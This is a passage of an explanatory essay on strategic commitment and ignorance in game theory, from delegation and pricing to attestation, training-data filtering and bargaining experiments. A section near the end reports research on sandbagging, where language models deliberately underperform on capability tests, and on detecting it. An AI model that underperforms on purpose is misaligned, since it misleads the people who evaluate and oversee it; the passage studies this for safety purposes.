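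A restriction of the wrong shape can leave a player worse off than no restriction. Bizzotto and colleagues describe a firm that must limit its output before competing with a rival, either to a middle range or to everything outside that range. If it commits to staying outside the range, the rival may expect it to produce very little and so produce more itself. Producing very little would then be the firm's best remaining option. To avoid this, the firm chooses the middle range and earns about a third less than it would have without a commitment.

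### A machine that can't count to ten

Giving up options can help in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts several rounds. Suppose two players play ten rounds. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Both will defect in the last round, since nothing comes after it. Cooperation in the ninth round therefore brings no reward in the tenth, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first round. Each player ends up with 10, but would have got 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

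In *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Neyman (1985) supposed that each player has to use a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. A two-state machine can cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the game.

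The best reply to that machine is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for a total of 31. This takes ten states. As long as the other player cooperates, a machine gets the same input every round, so if it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same loop until the game ends. A machine with nine states must therefore start defecting by the ninth round if it is to defect at all. That earns at most 24 + 4 + 1 = 29, so it does better to cooperate throughout and get 30. Two players whose machines have between two and nine states can therefore sustain full cooperation.

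A player can also gain when only her side is limited. If a principal sends a two-state delegate of this kind, a rival who can count rounds will cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. The rival gets 31 and the principal gets 27, still far better than 10. In Renou's terms, the principal has deleted nearly all her plans for the ten rounds and kept one that rewards cooperation. Renou found that deleting plans can even lead to an efficient outcome in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds.

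The principal loses 3 in the last round, but she can lose much more if a simple delegate makes mistakes. If it misreads one friendly move in the second round as a defection, it will defect for the remaining eight rounds. A delegate with more states could test whether the other side still wanted to cooperate, but the extra states might also let it count the ten rounds and defect in the last one.

### An entrant that stays small

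A small firm may be able to use a large rival's size to get the rival to tolerate it instead of driving it out. Gelman and Salop (1982) called this *judo economics* in *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars*.

Suppose an established firm, the incumbent, has 100 customers who will each pay up to 10, and production costs nothing. Customers prefer the incumbent when prices are equal. If a new firm can serve everyone, the incumbent earns more by matching any price it sets and keeping all the customers than by losing them. The new firm therefore stays out if entering costs anything.

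Now suppose the newcomer can serve only *k* customers and charges them *p*. If the incumbent matches that price, it keeps everyone and earns 100*p*. If it leaves its own price at 10, it loses *k* customers and earns 10(100 − *k*). It therefore tolerates the newcomer as long as

*k* ≤ 100 − 10*p*.

The newcomer maximises *pk* within this limit by charging 5 and serving 50 customers, which earns it 250. The incumbent earns 500 whether or not it matches. If the newcomer could serve one more customer at that price, the incumbent would earn only 490 by tolerating it, so the incumbent would match the price and the newcomer would earn nothing.

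Even an inefficient newcomer can survive this way. If serving each customer costs it 2, it should charge 6 and serve 40, which earns it 160. In either case, it has to turn away customers it could profitably serve if its rival didn't react. In the first example, 50 people keep paying 10 although they would rather pay 5.

The argument holds only if the incumbent charges everyone the same price. If it could identify the newcomer's customers and offer the discount only to them, it could fight without cutting its price to everyone else. Gelman and Salop mention contracts that entitle every buyer to any discount the seller gives another. These rule out selective discounts and so make the incumbent less dangerous to a small rival.

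The newcomer also has to convince the incumbent that it will stay small. Gelman and Salop point out that the newcomer might add capacity secretly or buy extra output from subcontractors. They suggest that a product with limited appeal may be more convincing, because changing it could mean new equipment and a new advertising campaign. However, Wauthy and Boccard (2016) found in *Relaxing Quality Differentiation through Capacity Limitation* that a newcomer facing a high-quality incumbent tends to limit only its capacity, without also lowering its quality. According to Cracau's *Judo Economics in Markets with Asymmetric Firms*, the newcomer may not need any limit if the firms already differ enough in cost or quality.

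### Shops that change their prices less often

Being slow to react can also soften competition. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers over about 18 months. Two of the retailers could change a price within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so weekly. When a weekly retailer changed the price of a product, the two fast ones made more changes to theirs over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

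Their model explains why the slow firms might not mind being slow. Suppose each of two firms sells 1 − (its own price) + (its rival's price), and production costs nothing. If both set prices once a week, simultaneously, each charges 1 and earns 1. If one can also revise its price halfway through the week, the slow firm knows that when it raises or cuts its price, its rival will do the same. It therefore charges 1.2, and the fast firm charges 1.1. The slow firm earns 1.08 and the fast one 1.21.

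If both firms are fast, they again set prices at the same time and earn 1 each. Either would then give up as much as 8% of its profit to become slower. But its rival would gain more from the change, so each would prefer that the other slow down, and the model doesn't determine which of them will.

In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown stressed that this isn't collusion, because the slower firms have little reason to compete on price. But when they fitted a version of the model to the five retailers, they estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumers' gains by 4%, compared with simultaneous pricing.

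The data don't show that any retailer chose to be slow for this reason. Brown and MacKay attribute the differences to the cost of better software, old systems designed for physical shops, and the trouble of reorganising. They found shipping costs were not the main reason for the price gaps, but accept that customers may be willing to pay more at some retailers. A slow firm also loses sales to its rival and can't adjust promptly when its costs or demand change.

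Pricing software can restrict a firm's discretion as well as its speed, because it follows a formula that the firm rewrites only occasionally. In the same example, suppose each firm's software charges 1 plus a third of the rival's price. Both then charge 1.5 and earn 1.5. Neither can do better with a different price, because any cut would lower the rival's price too. A manager who could reconsider at any moment would want to undercut a rival charging 1.5. However, Brown and MacKay showed that simple formulas like this can sustain almost any pair of prices, so using them doesn't guarantee good prices.

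### When crude estimates pay

A firm can gain much the same advantage when its analysts underestimate how strongly customers respond to its price. In the example, a firm that raises its price by 1 loses 1 unit of sales if its rival's price stays the same. But if the rival's price usually moves half as far in the same direction, analysts who compare only the firm's own prices and sales will conclude that it loses just 0.5. If the firm acts on that estimate, it will charge 1.5 and its rival will charge 1.25. The firm then earns 1.125, compared with 1 when both firms understand their customers correctly.

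Better analysts would tell the firm to cut its price to 1.125, which would earn it about 1.27 if the rival kept its own price unchanged. But the rival would respond, and both firms would end up charging 1 again.

In *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, Berman and Heller (2020) asked how sophisticated firms would want their analysis to be if each took account of the other's choice. In their model, firms underestimate how sensitive customers are to price and overestimate how well advertising works. When a higher price from one firm encourages the other to charge more, both earn more than they would with accurate estimates. The result reverses when firms respond to a rival's expansion by cutting back. A producer who overestimates demand may then expand and cause a rival to cut back, but if both overestimate it, they produce too much and earn less than two accurate producers would.

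Even where crude analysis helps against rivals, it is a poor guide to other decisions. A firm that believes its customers hardly notice prices may misjudge how much stock to order or whether to open another shop.

### One policy for every case

A principal can also limit a delegate's discretion by giving him one rule for situations that the delegate would prefer to handle differently. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2016) studies players who treat several games alike and whose opponents may be able to see this.

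Suppose a chain has shops in equal numbers of large and small towns. A shop earns 4 if no rival enters its town. If a rival enters, the shop earns 3 by fighting in a large town and nothing by fighting in a small one, while sharing the market earns it 1 in either. Rivals enter only where they expect the chain to share. If managers decide case by case, they would fight only in large towns, so rivals enter the small ones and the chain averages 2.5 per shop.

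If the chain has to choose one policy for all towns, it chooses to fight entrants, because fighting earns an average of 1.5 and sharing earns 1. Rivals then stay out everywhere, and the chain earns 4 per shop. But if a rival enters a small town by mistake, the shop there has to fight even though it would rather share.

The rule backfires if more than two-thirds of the towns are small. Sharing is then the better single policy, so the chain loses its credible threat in the large towns as well. With four small towns for every large one, it earns 1 per shop instead of the 1.6 it would earn by deciding case by case.

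Someone can also simplify by ignoring small differences in payoff. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) considers players who group payoffs into categories and treat all payoffs in a category as equally good. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above, two players who saw 3 and 4 as equally good would have no reason to defect against a partner who cooperated. They would have no reason to cooperate either, so their cooperation would be fragile. Coarse preferences also change what the players want, whereas the chain's rule only limits how they pursue it.

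### Ministers who can't choose their moment

The delegates considered so far influence a principal's rivals. A principal may also choose a less capable delegate because she fears that a capable one would harm her.

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) describes a ruler whose chief minister might join a plot. A competent minister is better at judging whether the plot would succeed. Suppose loyalty is worth 4 to the minister, a successful betrayal 10, and a failed one −10, and there is a 30% chance that the ruler is too weak to survive a plot. A minister who can't tell whether the ruler is weak expects −4 from betrayal, so he stays loyal. One who can tell will betray a weak ruler, so his promise of loyalty is no more credible than the investor's partner's promise of honesty once the partner knew which fraud would work.

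The ruler could make the competent minister loyal by raising his reward from 4 to 10. Otherwise the ruler has to accept the risk of betrayal or appoint someone less able. Egorov and Sonin concluded that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially likely to sacrifice competence. In the example, a competent minister has more opportunities to betray a weaker ruler. But if the ruler is more than 70% likely to fall, even a minister who can't judge the moment will join the plot. Such a minister also can't warn the ruler that he is weak.

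In *Codes of the Underworld*, a study of how criminals communicate and establish trust, Gambetta (2009) argues that incompetence can itself be a sign of loyalty. One of his examples comes from Italian universities, where some professors control appointments by trading favours. A good researcher could make a career without their help and might stop returning favours. A poor one has nowhere else to go, so the professors can rely on him, though his students get a worse teacher. He is dependable because he lacks alternatives, whereas Egorov and Sonin's minister is dependable because he can't judge when to strike.

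## Does the other side have to see the restriction, and can it be verified?

Most of the examples so far have assumed that the other side can tell whether a delegate is restricted. When it can't, the advantage of the restriction often disappears. For example, a minister who can't judge when to strike at his ruler is a safe appointment only as long as no clever adviser helps him in private, and the ruler may know the minister's limits without knowing about the adviser.

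The investor's partner was trustworthy while he didn't know which of two frauds would work. If the investor assumes he is still ignorant and puts her money in, he can raise his payoff from 2 to 3 by finding out which fraud works. He will do so whenever it costs him less than 1. She expects this and stays out, so he gets nothing. He may intend not to look, but she can't tell him apart from a partner who has looked. If finding out costs more than 1, she can trust him without watching him.

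### Declining to look in public

Some kinds of ignorance are easy to see. The partner in the envelope game watches the chooser leave the envelope sealed, and a manager knows whether the owner has sent anyone to monitor him. In other cases, a player has to find a way to show that he hasn't looked.

Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, give the example of a government agency that wants an internet supplier but doesn't know which of two technical solutions it needs. The agency can publish a report on its operations that would show bidders which one it needs. A small firm can invest in one solution before bidding, or invest in neither and bid high. A large firm won't invest, and only chooses between a high bid and a low one.

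If both firms read the report, the small firm invests in the right solution, the large firm bids low in response, and each gets a payoff of 1. If the small firm visibly doesn't read it, investing is too risky, so it bids high. The large firm can then bid high as well, and each gets 2. The agency, which wanted low bids, is worse off.

A promise not to read the report would not be credible, because if the large firm believed it and bid high, the small firm could get 3 by secretly reading the report and investing in the right solution. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small firm could submit its bid before the report comes out, so that reading it later could not help. Their analysis assumes that everyone sees who has looked and that nobody can reverse the choice of whether to look. Without those conditions, looking is never worse than not looking, just as for someone who decides alone.

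Whoever provides the information can also adapt. The agency might, for example, give the large firm extra information that would make it a tougher competitor if the small firm refused to read. Taneva and Wiseman found that the option to refuse can leave every player worse off, even when the provider is trying to help them.

### Knowing, and being known to know

Examples in which knowledge hurts a player usually compare two separate games, one in which he has the information and one in which he doesn't, and everyone knows which game they are playing. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) objected to this method and argued for putting both situations inside one larger game, so that the other players' information stays the same. He proved that a player who alone becomes better informed in this way can't be worse off in equilibrium.

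Suppose a quarter of all partners know which fraud works, and the investor can't tell which ones. She gets 2 from investing with an ignorant partner and nothing from investing with an informed one, an average of 1.5. That is more than the 1 she keeps by staying out, so she invests. The informed partners get 3 and the ignorant ones get 2. If more than half of the partners are informed, she stays out, and even the ignorant partners get nothing.

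A partner is therefore harmed by what the investor believes he knows, rather than by the knowledge itself. Neyman's result is consistent with visible ignorance helping a partner, but it implies that a hidden restriction has no strategic benefit. It also gives the partner a reason to feign ignorance, because he does best when he knows which fraud works and the investor thinks he doesn't.

### A slightly unreliable view

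Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of error in observing a commitment can destroy its advantage. In his example, a leader either commits or stays free, and a follower then yields or resists. The table gives the payoffs, with the leader's first, as Turocy (2016) reproduces them in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
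|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader stays free | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more by staying free, whatever the follower does. The follower prefers to yield to a committed leader and to resist a free one. The leader therefore commits and gets 5 if she sees his choice perfectly, but stays free and gets 4 if she sees nothing.

Now suppose she gets the wrong impression one time in a hundred. If she is certain that he will commit, she will treat any sign that he hasn't as a mistake and yield anyway. But then he can stay free and collect 6, so she can't be certain that he will commit. In the only equilibrium where neither acts at random, he stays free and she resists. The argument also holds if she is wrong one time in a million.

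Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out random choices. In another equilibrium, the leader commits 99% of the time. When the follower sees no commitment, she is then as likely to be mistaken as to be right, so she is willing to choose at random. If she then yields 49% of the time, he does equally well by committing and by staying free. He averages 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy found that such an equilibrium exists if her impression is right at least 75% of the time. More generally, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in nearly all games at least one of the outcomes that make sense under perfect observation survives small errors in observation.

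Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute on students in Berlin, using similar payoffs. Each of three versions had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds with a new opponent each time. In the last round, 14 leaders committed when there was no chance of error in what followers saw, 19 when there was a 1% chance, and 14 when there was a 10% chance. Followers mostly believed what they saw. In the versions with errors, they resisted in only 16 of the 212 cases in which they saw a commitment.

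Leaders needed some experience to discover this. In the first round with a 10% chance of error, only 7 of 20 committed. The game also gave each player just two options, and Huck and Müller thought leaders might lose part of their advantage with more. Still, occasional mistakes seem much less damaging in practice than Bagwell's argument suggests.

Making the follower pay to see the leader's action can have the same effect as giving her an unreliable view of it. If she is sure that he has committed himself, she won't pay even a small fee to check, and if she doesn't check, he has no reason to commit. *The Fragility of Commitment* found that in many standard games a small fee leaves the players with the same payoffs as if the leader's action were invisible, although commitment regains its value if they aren't perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation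 Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium with random choices that fully preserves the value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a view to pay for. Someone who wants others to believe in a restriction would still be wise to let them check it for free.

### Changing the agreement in private

Even if everyone sees a restriction at the start, the principal and the delegate may later drop it without telling anyone. Schelling's house buyer had this problem when the seller could pay to cancel the buyer's bet. In a 1988 article on contracts that commit a firm against outsiders, Dewatripont showed that private information between the parties can prevent them from dropping the restriction. In his example, an established firm signs a contract with its workers to discourage a rival from entering the market.

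Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm promises its workers it will keep a second shift running. If a rival enters, it loses 8 with the second shift running and earns 4 without it. But once the rival has entered, the firm could save 6 by closing the shift, so it would like to pay the workers to release it from its promise.

Closing the shift would cost the workers either 2 or 5. If the firm knows which, it pays them that amount and closes the shift. The rival foresees this and enters despite the contract. Now suppose only the workers know their loss, and each amount is equally likely. An offer of 5 always succeeds and leaves the firm with a gain of 1. An offer of 2 succeeds half the time and leaves the firm with a gain of 4 when it does, for an average gain of 2. The firm therefore offers 2, and the shift stays open half the time. The rival would lose 2 on average by entering, so it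 stays out.

The rival has to know that the workers have a secret, but not what it is. The outcome also depends on who makes the offer. If the workers could set the price, they would ask for 6, the firm would accept, and the shift would always close.

Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, applied the same idea to debt. In their starting model, a heavily indebted firm produces more than it otherwise would, because its shareholders get the profits in good times while its lenders bear some of the losses in bad times. A competitor who sees the debt produces less. But the extra output reduces what the shareholders and lenders earn together, so the shareholders would like to buy back the debt secretly just before deciding how much to produce. If the lenders know as much as the shareholders, the shareholders buy back all of it. The competitor expects this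 and ignores the debt.

Now suppose that after borrowing, the firm privately learns whether its prospects are good or poor. If they are good, it buys back all its debt. If they are poor, it leaves some of the debt in place to convince lenders of this, so that they sell the rest for less than they would ask from a firm with good prospects. The competitor can't see any of this in time, but it knows that some debt may remain, so it still holds back and part of the original commitment survives.

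### Hiring a delegate whose instructions are secret

Outsiders may never have seen the agreement. The economist Michael Katz showed in 1991 that if nobody else can see a delegate's contract, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with the delegate as without. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, replied that people can often see whether someone has hired a delegate, even if they can't see the terms.

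In their example, a proposer can offer a responder either 1 or 5 out of 6. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting for himself would accept 1, so the proposer would offer 1. Suppose the responder instead hires a delegate and pays him only if he refuses the low offer or accepts the high one. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. A low offer gives the proposer 5 if the delegate is soft and accepts it, but nothing if the delegate is tough and refuses it. A high offer gives the proposer 1 either way. He therefore makes the high offer if he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the delegate is tough.

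Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should infer that a responder who has hired a delegate has hired a tough one. A soft delegate would win the responder no more than he could get by himself, and the responder would also have to pay a fee, so nobody would hire one.

This reasoning is much weaker when people have other motives for hiring a delegate. A busy client uses a lawyer to save time, and a company may use an AI agent because it is cheap, so the other side learns little about the delegate's instructions from seeing that one was hired. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the responder can't change the contract once the game begins. If he received a low offer, he would gain 1 by paying the delegate the same fee to accept it.

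### Proving that a program has forgotten

The owner of an AI agent can usually change it without asking anyone. An agent like that can't hold out for more money the way a worker with a secret can, so Dewatripont's solution doesn't carry over. But outsiders can sometimes check exactly what program is running, which is an advantage programs have over people.

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a computer's hardware, designed to stop everyone, including the machine's owner, from reading or altering the program and data inside. *Remote attestation* lets an outsider verify which program is running there. The hardware computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it with a secret key. The outsider compares the hash with that of a program she has already examined, and checks the signature to confirm that the hash came from genuine hardware.

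*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers what players could gain if they could forget on purpose. Schlegel and Sun add an imaginary pill to a game. A player who takes it loses certain memories but remembers taking it, and the other players see him take it. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a program in a sealed environment that deletes the information after use. They cite tests on one generation of Nvidia chips in which running language models in such an environment slowed them by less than 7%.

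In one of their examples, a shop sells to the same customer on two days. He wants one unit each day and values each unit at the same amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers him, it charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if he bought on the first day and 0.3 if he didn't. Knowing this, he buys on the first day only if he values the product at 0.6 or more. The shop earns 0.9 from the 40% of customers who buy twice and 0.3 from the 30% who buy only on the second day, an average of 0.45 per customer.

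If the shop forgets the customer overnight, it charges 0.5 on both days and he has no reason to hold back. Half of all customers buy twice, so the shop earns an average of 0.5 per customer. The customer's expected gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, forgetting can benefit both sides. Someone selling a secret can't prove its worth without revealing it, but a buyer's agent could read the secret first and delete it if the buyer and seller didn't agree on a price.

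The customer has to believe that the shop really forgets. If he does, the shop can profit by secretly keeping a record. On the second day it would still charge 0.5 to anyone who had bought, but offer 0.25 to anyone who hadn't, and its average earnings would rise to 0.5625. A customer who suspected this would again hold back from buying on the first day to get the lower price, and the shop would lose the benefit of forgetting.

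Attestation can show that the program in the sealed environment deletes its own copy, but it can't rule out copies elsewhere. A shop's payment system or security camera might also have recorded the customer. The proof is convincing only if the information can't have reached the shop by another route.

The seal itself may also fail. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks from 2016 to 2018 that extracted protected data by timing a processor's memory accesses or observing which parts of memory a program used, and they mention partial defences. The danger is greater here than in most uses of this technology, because the person with a motive to break the seal often owns the machine and has physical possession of it.

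### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A hash can identify an AI model without revealing what information the model contains. One way to limit that information is to leave material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this as a protection against misuse. They removed text related to biological threats, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or between 8% and 9% of the documents.

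O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did no better than guessing on one form of their test and lost no ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were still substantially resistant to learning it, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, an alternative method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a topic.

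The protection failed when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the models were both retrained and given the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can be useful, because a company that keeps control of its model could let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material and refuse everyone else. But it seriously weakens a commitment, because the owner can give the model a document containing the missing material whenever he likes. To make the restriction believable, he would also have to prove what the model reads while it is working.

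### Failing a test on purpose

The other side might test the delegate. A good score shows that a model has an ability, but a poor score doesn't rule it out, because the model may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a general-knowledge test and then told them to aim for particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to being told to underperform. A principal might therefore be able to make his agent look incapable to a rival just by telling it to do badly on the test.

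*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried to detect sandbagging with a method that psychologists use on people suspected of faking an impairment. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-choice questions right. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that the person knew the right answers and avoided them. A score of 25 could come from either real ignorance or careful faking.

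The small models in the study didn't fail in this revealing way. When told to underperform, one of them favoured answers in a particular position on the list. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), examined whether such patterns could be a warning sign, but noted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both a normal pattern and a low score.

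Trying to teach the model what it seems not to know is probably a better check. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research showing that when further training only hides an ability, a little more training can bring it back. Slow learning is therefore better evidence of real ignorance than a low score. But the other side would need a copy of the model to run this check independently, and few companies would give one to a rival.

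## What happens when people and institutions try it?

In a laboratory, researchers control what each player sees and can tell the other players about it, so no one needs sealed hardware to prove that a player is ignorant. The researchers can therefore test whether people choose a restriction when it would help them, and whether it then works.

### Choosing not to see a claim

Poulsen and Roos tested the claims game, in which a responder can gain by not seeing the first claim, on 254 people in Copenhagen. Each pair had 100 points to divide, worth about $3.60. Players kept the same role for 15 rounds, with a new random pairing each round. In some versions of the game, the responder could decide whether to see the first claim. The table shows how often responders chose not to see it and how many points they earned on average.

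| Version | Didn't look | Earned without looking | Earned by looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant sees the responder's choice before claiming | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Responder chooses before the claim, but the claimant doesn't see the choice | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| Responder chooses after the claim | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| Responder always sees the claim | – | – | 34.6 |

When claimants could see whether responders chose to look, at first fewer than 40% of responders declined to, but more than 85% declined towards the end. Responders who had earned well without looking were more likely to decline again. When claimants couldn't see the choice, most responders looked from the start, as the theory predicts.

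Ignorance also led to the even split that Poulsen and Roos had assumed. When claimants knew that the responder wasn't looking, they asked for exactly 50 in 90% of cases, and responders asked for 50 in 88%. Claimants who didn't know this went on asking for about 60, so a responder who asked for half often left both players with nothing.

Seeing the claim hurt responders much less than the theory predicts. A responder who sees it should get at most 1 point, but those who always saw it earned 34.6. Claimants asked for about 60 points from these responders, not the predicted 99, and responders often deliberately blocked greedy claims. When the claim was 80, about 70% of them asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing.

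Responders who visibly declined to look at the claim earned about 12 points more than those who always saw it, compared with the roughly 49 more that the theory predicts. Claimants' average fell by only about 3 points, from 48.9 to 46.1. Most of the responders' gain came from agreements that would otherwise have failed.

That comparison may overstate the benefit of ignorance, because the people who chose not to look may have been better players in other ways. A safer comparison includes everyone who had a visible choice, whether or not they looked. Those responders averaged about 42 points, still 7 more than the responders who always saw the claim.

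People may be slower to learn this in more complicated games. Poulsen and Roos cite an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann in which two firms chose how much to produce. Each firm did best by moving early, without seeing its rival's choice, but a substantial share of players waited, and that share fell very slowly. A bargainer who looks at the other side's move soon notices that others are exploiting him, but a player in the production game also has to work out how the two firms' output affects their profits. Someone who negotiates an important contract only once can't learn through repetition.

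### Not knowing how an offer affects the other side

The blind responder in Copenhagen didn't know what the other player had done. A negotiator may also avoid learning how much her own proposal would hurt the other side. Conrads and Irlenbusch tested this in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (2011) with 592 people in Cologne, each of whom played once.

A proposer chose between two offers, one giving her €6 and the other €4. There were two equally likely cases. In one, the responder would get €1 from the €6 offer and €5 from the €4 offer. In the other, he would get €5 from the €6 offer and €1 from the €4 offer. The responder always knew which case applied. If he refused, both got nothing.

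When their interests conflicted, the proposer's €6 offer left the responder with only €1. A responder who cared only about money would accept it regardless of what the proposer knew, so her ignorance could affect his decision only by changing what he thought of her.

The table shows how many responders were willing to accept the €1.

| How the proposer came to be informed or ignorant | Accepted from an informed proposer | Accepted from an ignorant proposer |
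|---|---|---|
| The researchers decided | 11 of 16 (69%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| She chose, and the responder knew it | 14 of 35 (40%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| She chose, but an attempt to look failed half the time | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |

When the researchers imposed ignorance, ignorant proposers earned €5.69 on average and informed ones earned €5.19. When proposers could choose and responders knew their choice, 24% stayed ignorant, but they didn't earn significantly more or less than those who chose to be informed.

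The acceptance rates suggest why. A proposer who stayed ignorant and always asked for €6 could expect about €4.75. A proposer who looked could ask for €4 when asking for €6 would have left the responder with €1, and €6 otherwise. That proposer could expect €5, because responders accepted all such offers. Staying ignorant was better only for a proposer who would have asked for €6 even after looking.

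Ignorant proposers did better when the responder couldn't tell whether their ignorance was deliberate. In the version where looking sometimes failed, they earned €5.20 on average, compared with €4.83 for those who succeeded in looking. Again, 24% of proposers chose not to look. A principal who wants to use ignorance this way may therefore do better if it seems accidental. Commitment, by contrast, usually requires the other side to be sure that the restriction is real.

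The differences in acceptance are based on small groups. The gap between 40% and 58% could easily be due to chance, since only 12 responders faced a proposer who had openly chosen ignorance in the conflicting case. Asking the same people about both situations gives better evidence. Of the 35 responders who faced an informed proposer in that version, 14 accepted the €1, and 21 said they would have accepted it from an ignorant proposer.

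The responders who were more forgiving of ignorance may have been too generous. Conrads and Irlenbusch asked the 23 proposers who had openly stayed ignorant what they would have offered if they had looked and found a conflict. Twelve said they would still have asked for €6, whereas only 3 of the 35 proposers who did look and find a conflict asked for €6.

Responders were also more likely to reject an offer of €1 when the proposer could have stayed ignorant of its effect on them but chose to find out. They accepted it from only 40% of these proposers, compared with 69% of those whom the researchers had informed. Conrads and Irlenbusch suggest that asking for €6 seemed more hostile when the proposer had deliberately found out what it would do.

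Some proposers may have wanted to hide the consequences from themselves as well as from the responder. In similar experiments where the other person cannot refuse, about half of participants avoid free information about whether their choice will hurt him. But when Conrads and Irlenbusch hid the proposer's choice from the responder, only about 12% of proposers stayed ignorant, half as many as when the responder might learn of it, so some proposers evidently expected their ignorance to influence him.

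This experiment supports Schelling's remark that ignorance can be a strength in bargaining, but not his argument about commitment. The ignorant proposer gained because people blamed her less, not because she was more committed. She had the same options as an informed proposer, and her threat to leave the responder with nothing was no more credible.

Other experiments have found that ignorance weakens a bargainer. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 study by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators offered less when they knew their opponent was unaware of how much money there was to divide, and so didn't know how much he could ask for.

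### Hiding an investment

Fairness can also work against a restriction. *Hold-up* occurs when one party makes an investment that is valuable only in a particular relationship and the other party then takes the benefit. Hiding the investment should help, for much the same reason that an owner may do better not to see her manager's machine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier can spend 4 on a machine that cuts her cost of filling an order from 10 to 2. The order is worth 14 to the buyer, who names the price. If he sees the machine, he offers 2. She would lose the 4 she spent on it, so she doesn't buy it.

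If he can't see whether she has bought the machine, an offer of 2 is risky because she will refuse it if she hasn't bought one. In equilibrium, she buys the machine a third of the time and he offers 10 half the time. An offer of 10 always succeeds and earns him 4, while an offer of 2 earns him 12 a third of the time, which also averages 4. She spends 4 on the machine for an even chance of gaining 8. Hiding the investment raises the probability that she buys the machine from zero to a third.

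But a fair-minded buyer might have rewarded an investment he could see. If he would pay 8 for the order after seeing that the seller had bought the machine, she would always buy it. When the machine is hidden, he doesn't know whether she deserves the higher price.

*Does Making Specific Investments Unobservable Boost Investment Incentives?* (Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans, 2007) reports an experiment on this conflict. The results matched the standard prediction when players had little scope to act on fairness, but the prediction needed qualifying when they had more. A company that deals with a supplier more distantly may therefore weaken a source of trust that already encouraged the supplier to invest. This risk is greatest when the two have treated each other well, and that is also when they least need a new commitment device.

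### Helping without checking the cost

The envelope game predicts that people will trust someone more if he agrees to help without checking how much he would have to give up. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). They recorded whether people chose to see exactly how much they would give up by helping in one experiment, and how long people spent considering it in the other. People were less likely to check, and decided more quickly, when others could observe how they decided.

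Later work gives this finding less support. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one result from the article on a sample of 1,826, up from 735 in the original. The replication failed, according to the entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* in FORRT's public database. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that such a failure applies only to the result they retested, so the article's other findings may still hold.

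Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the study on a larger scale. They recruited about 13,000 people in Britain for five experiments. One experiment, with about 1,300 pairs, closely followed the original test of helping.

One member of each pair, the helper, started with 10p. She read about a person who had trusted a stranger with his money and got nothing back. She could pay to give this victim 15p, knowing only that it would cost her between nothing and 10p. Before deciding, she could check the exact cost, which was always 5p.

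Her partner, the observer, then chose how much of 10p to send her. The researchers tripled whatever he sent, and she decided what share to return. The amount he sent measured his trust, and the share she returned measured her trustworthiness. He could base his decision on whether she had checked the cost in half the pairs, and only on whether she had helped in the other half.

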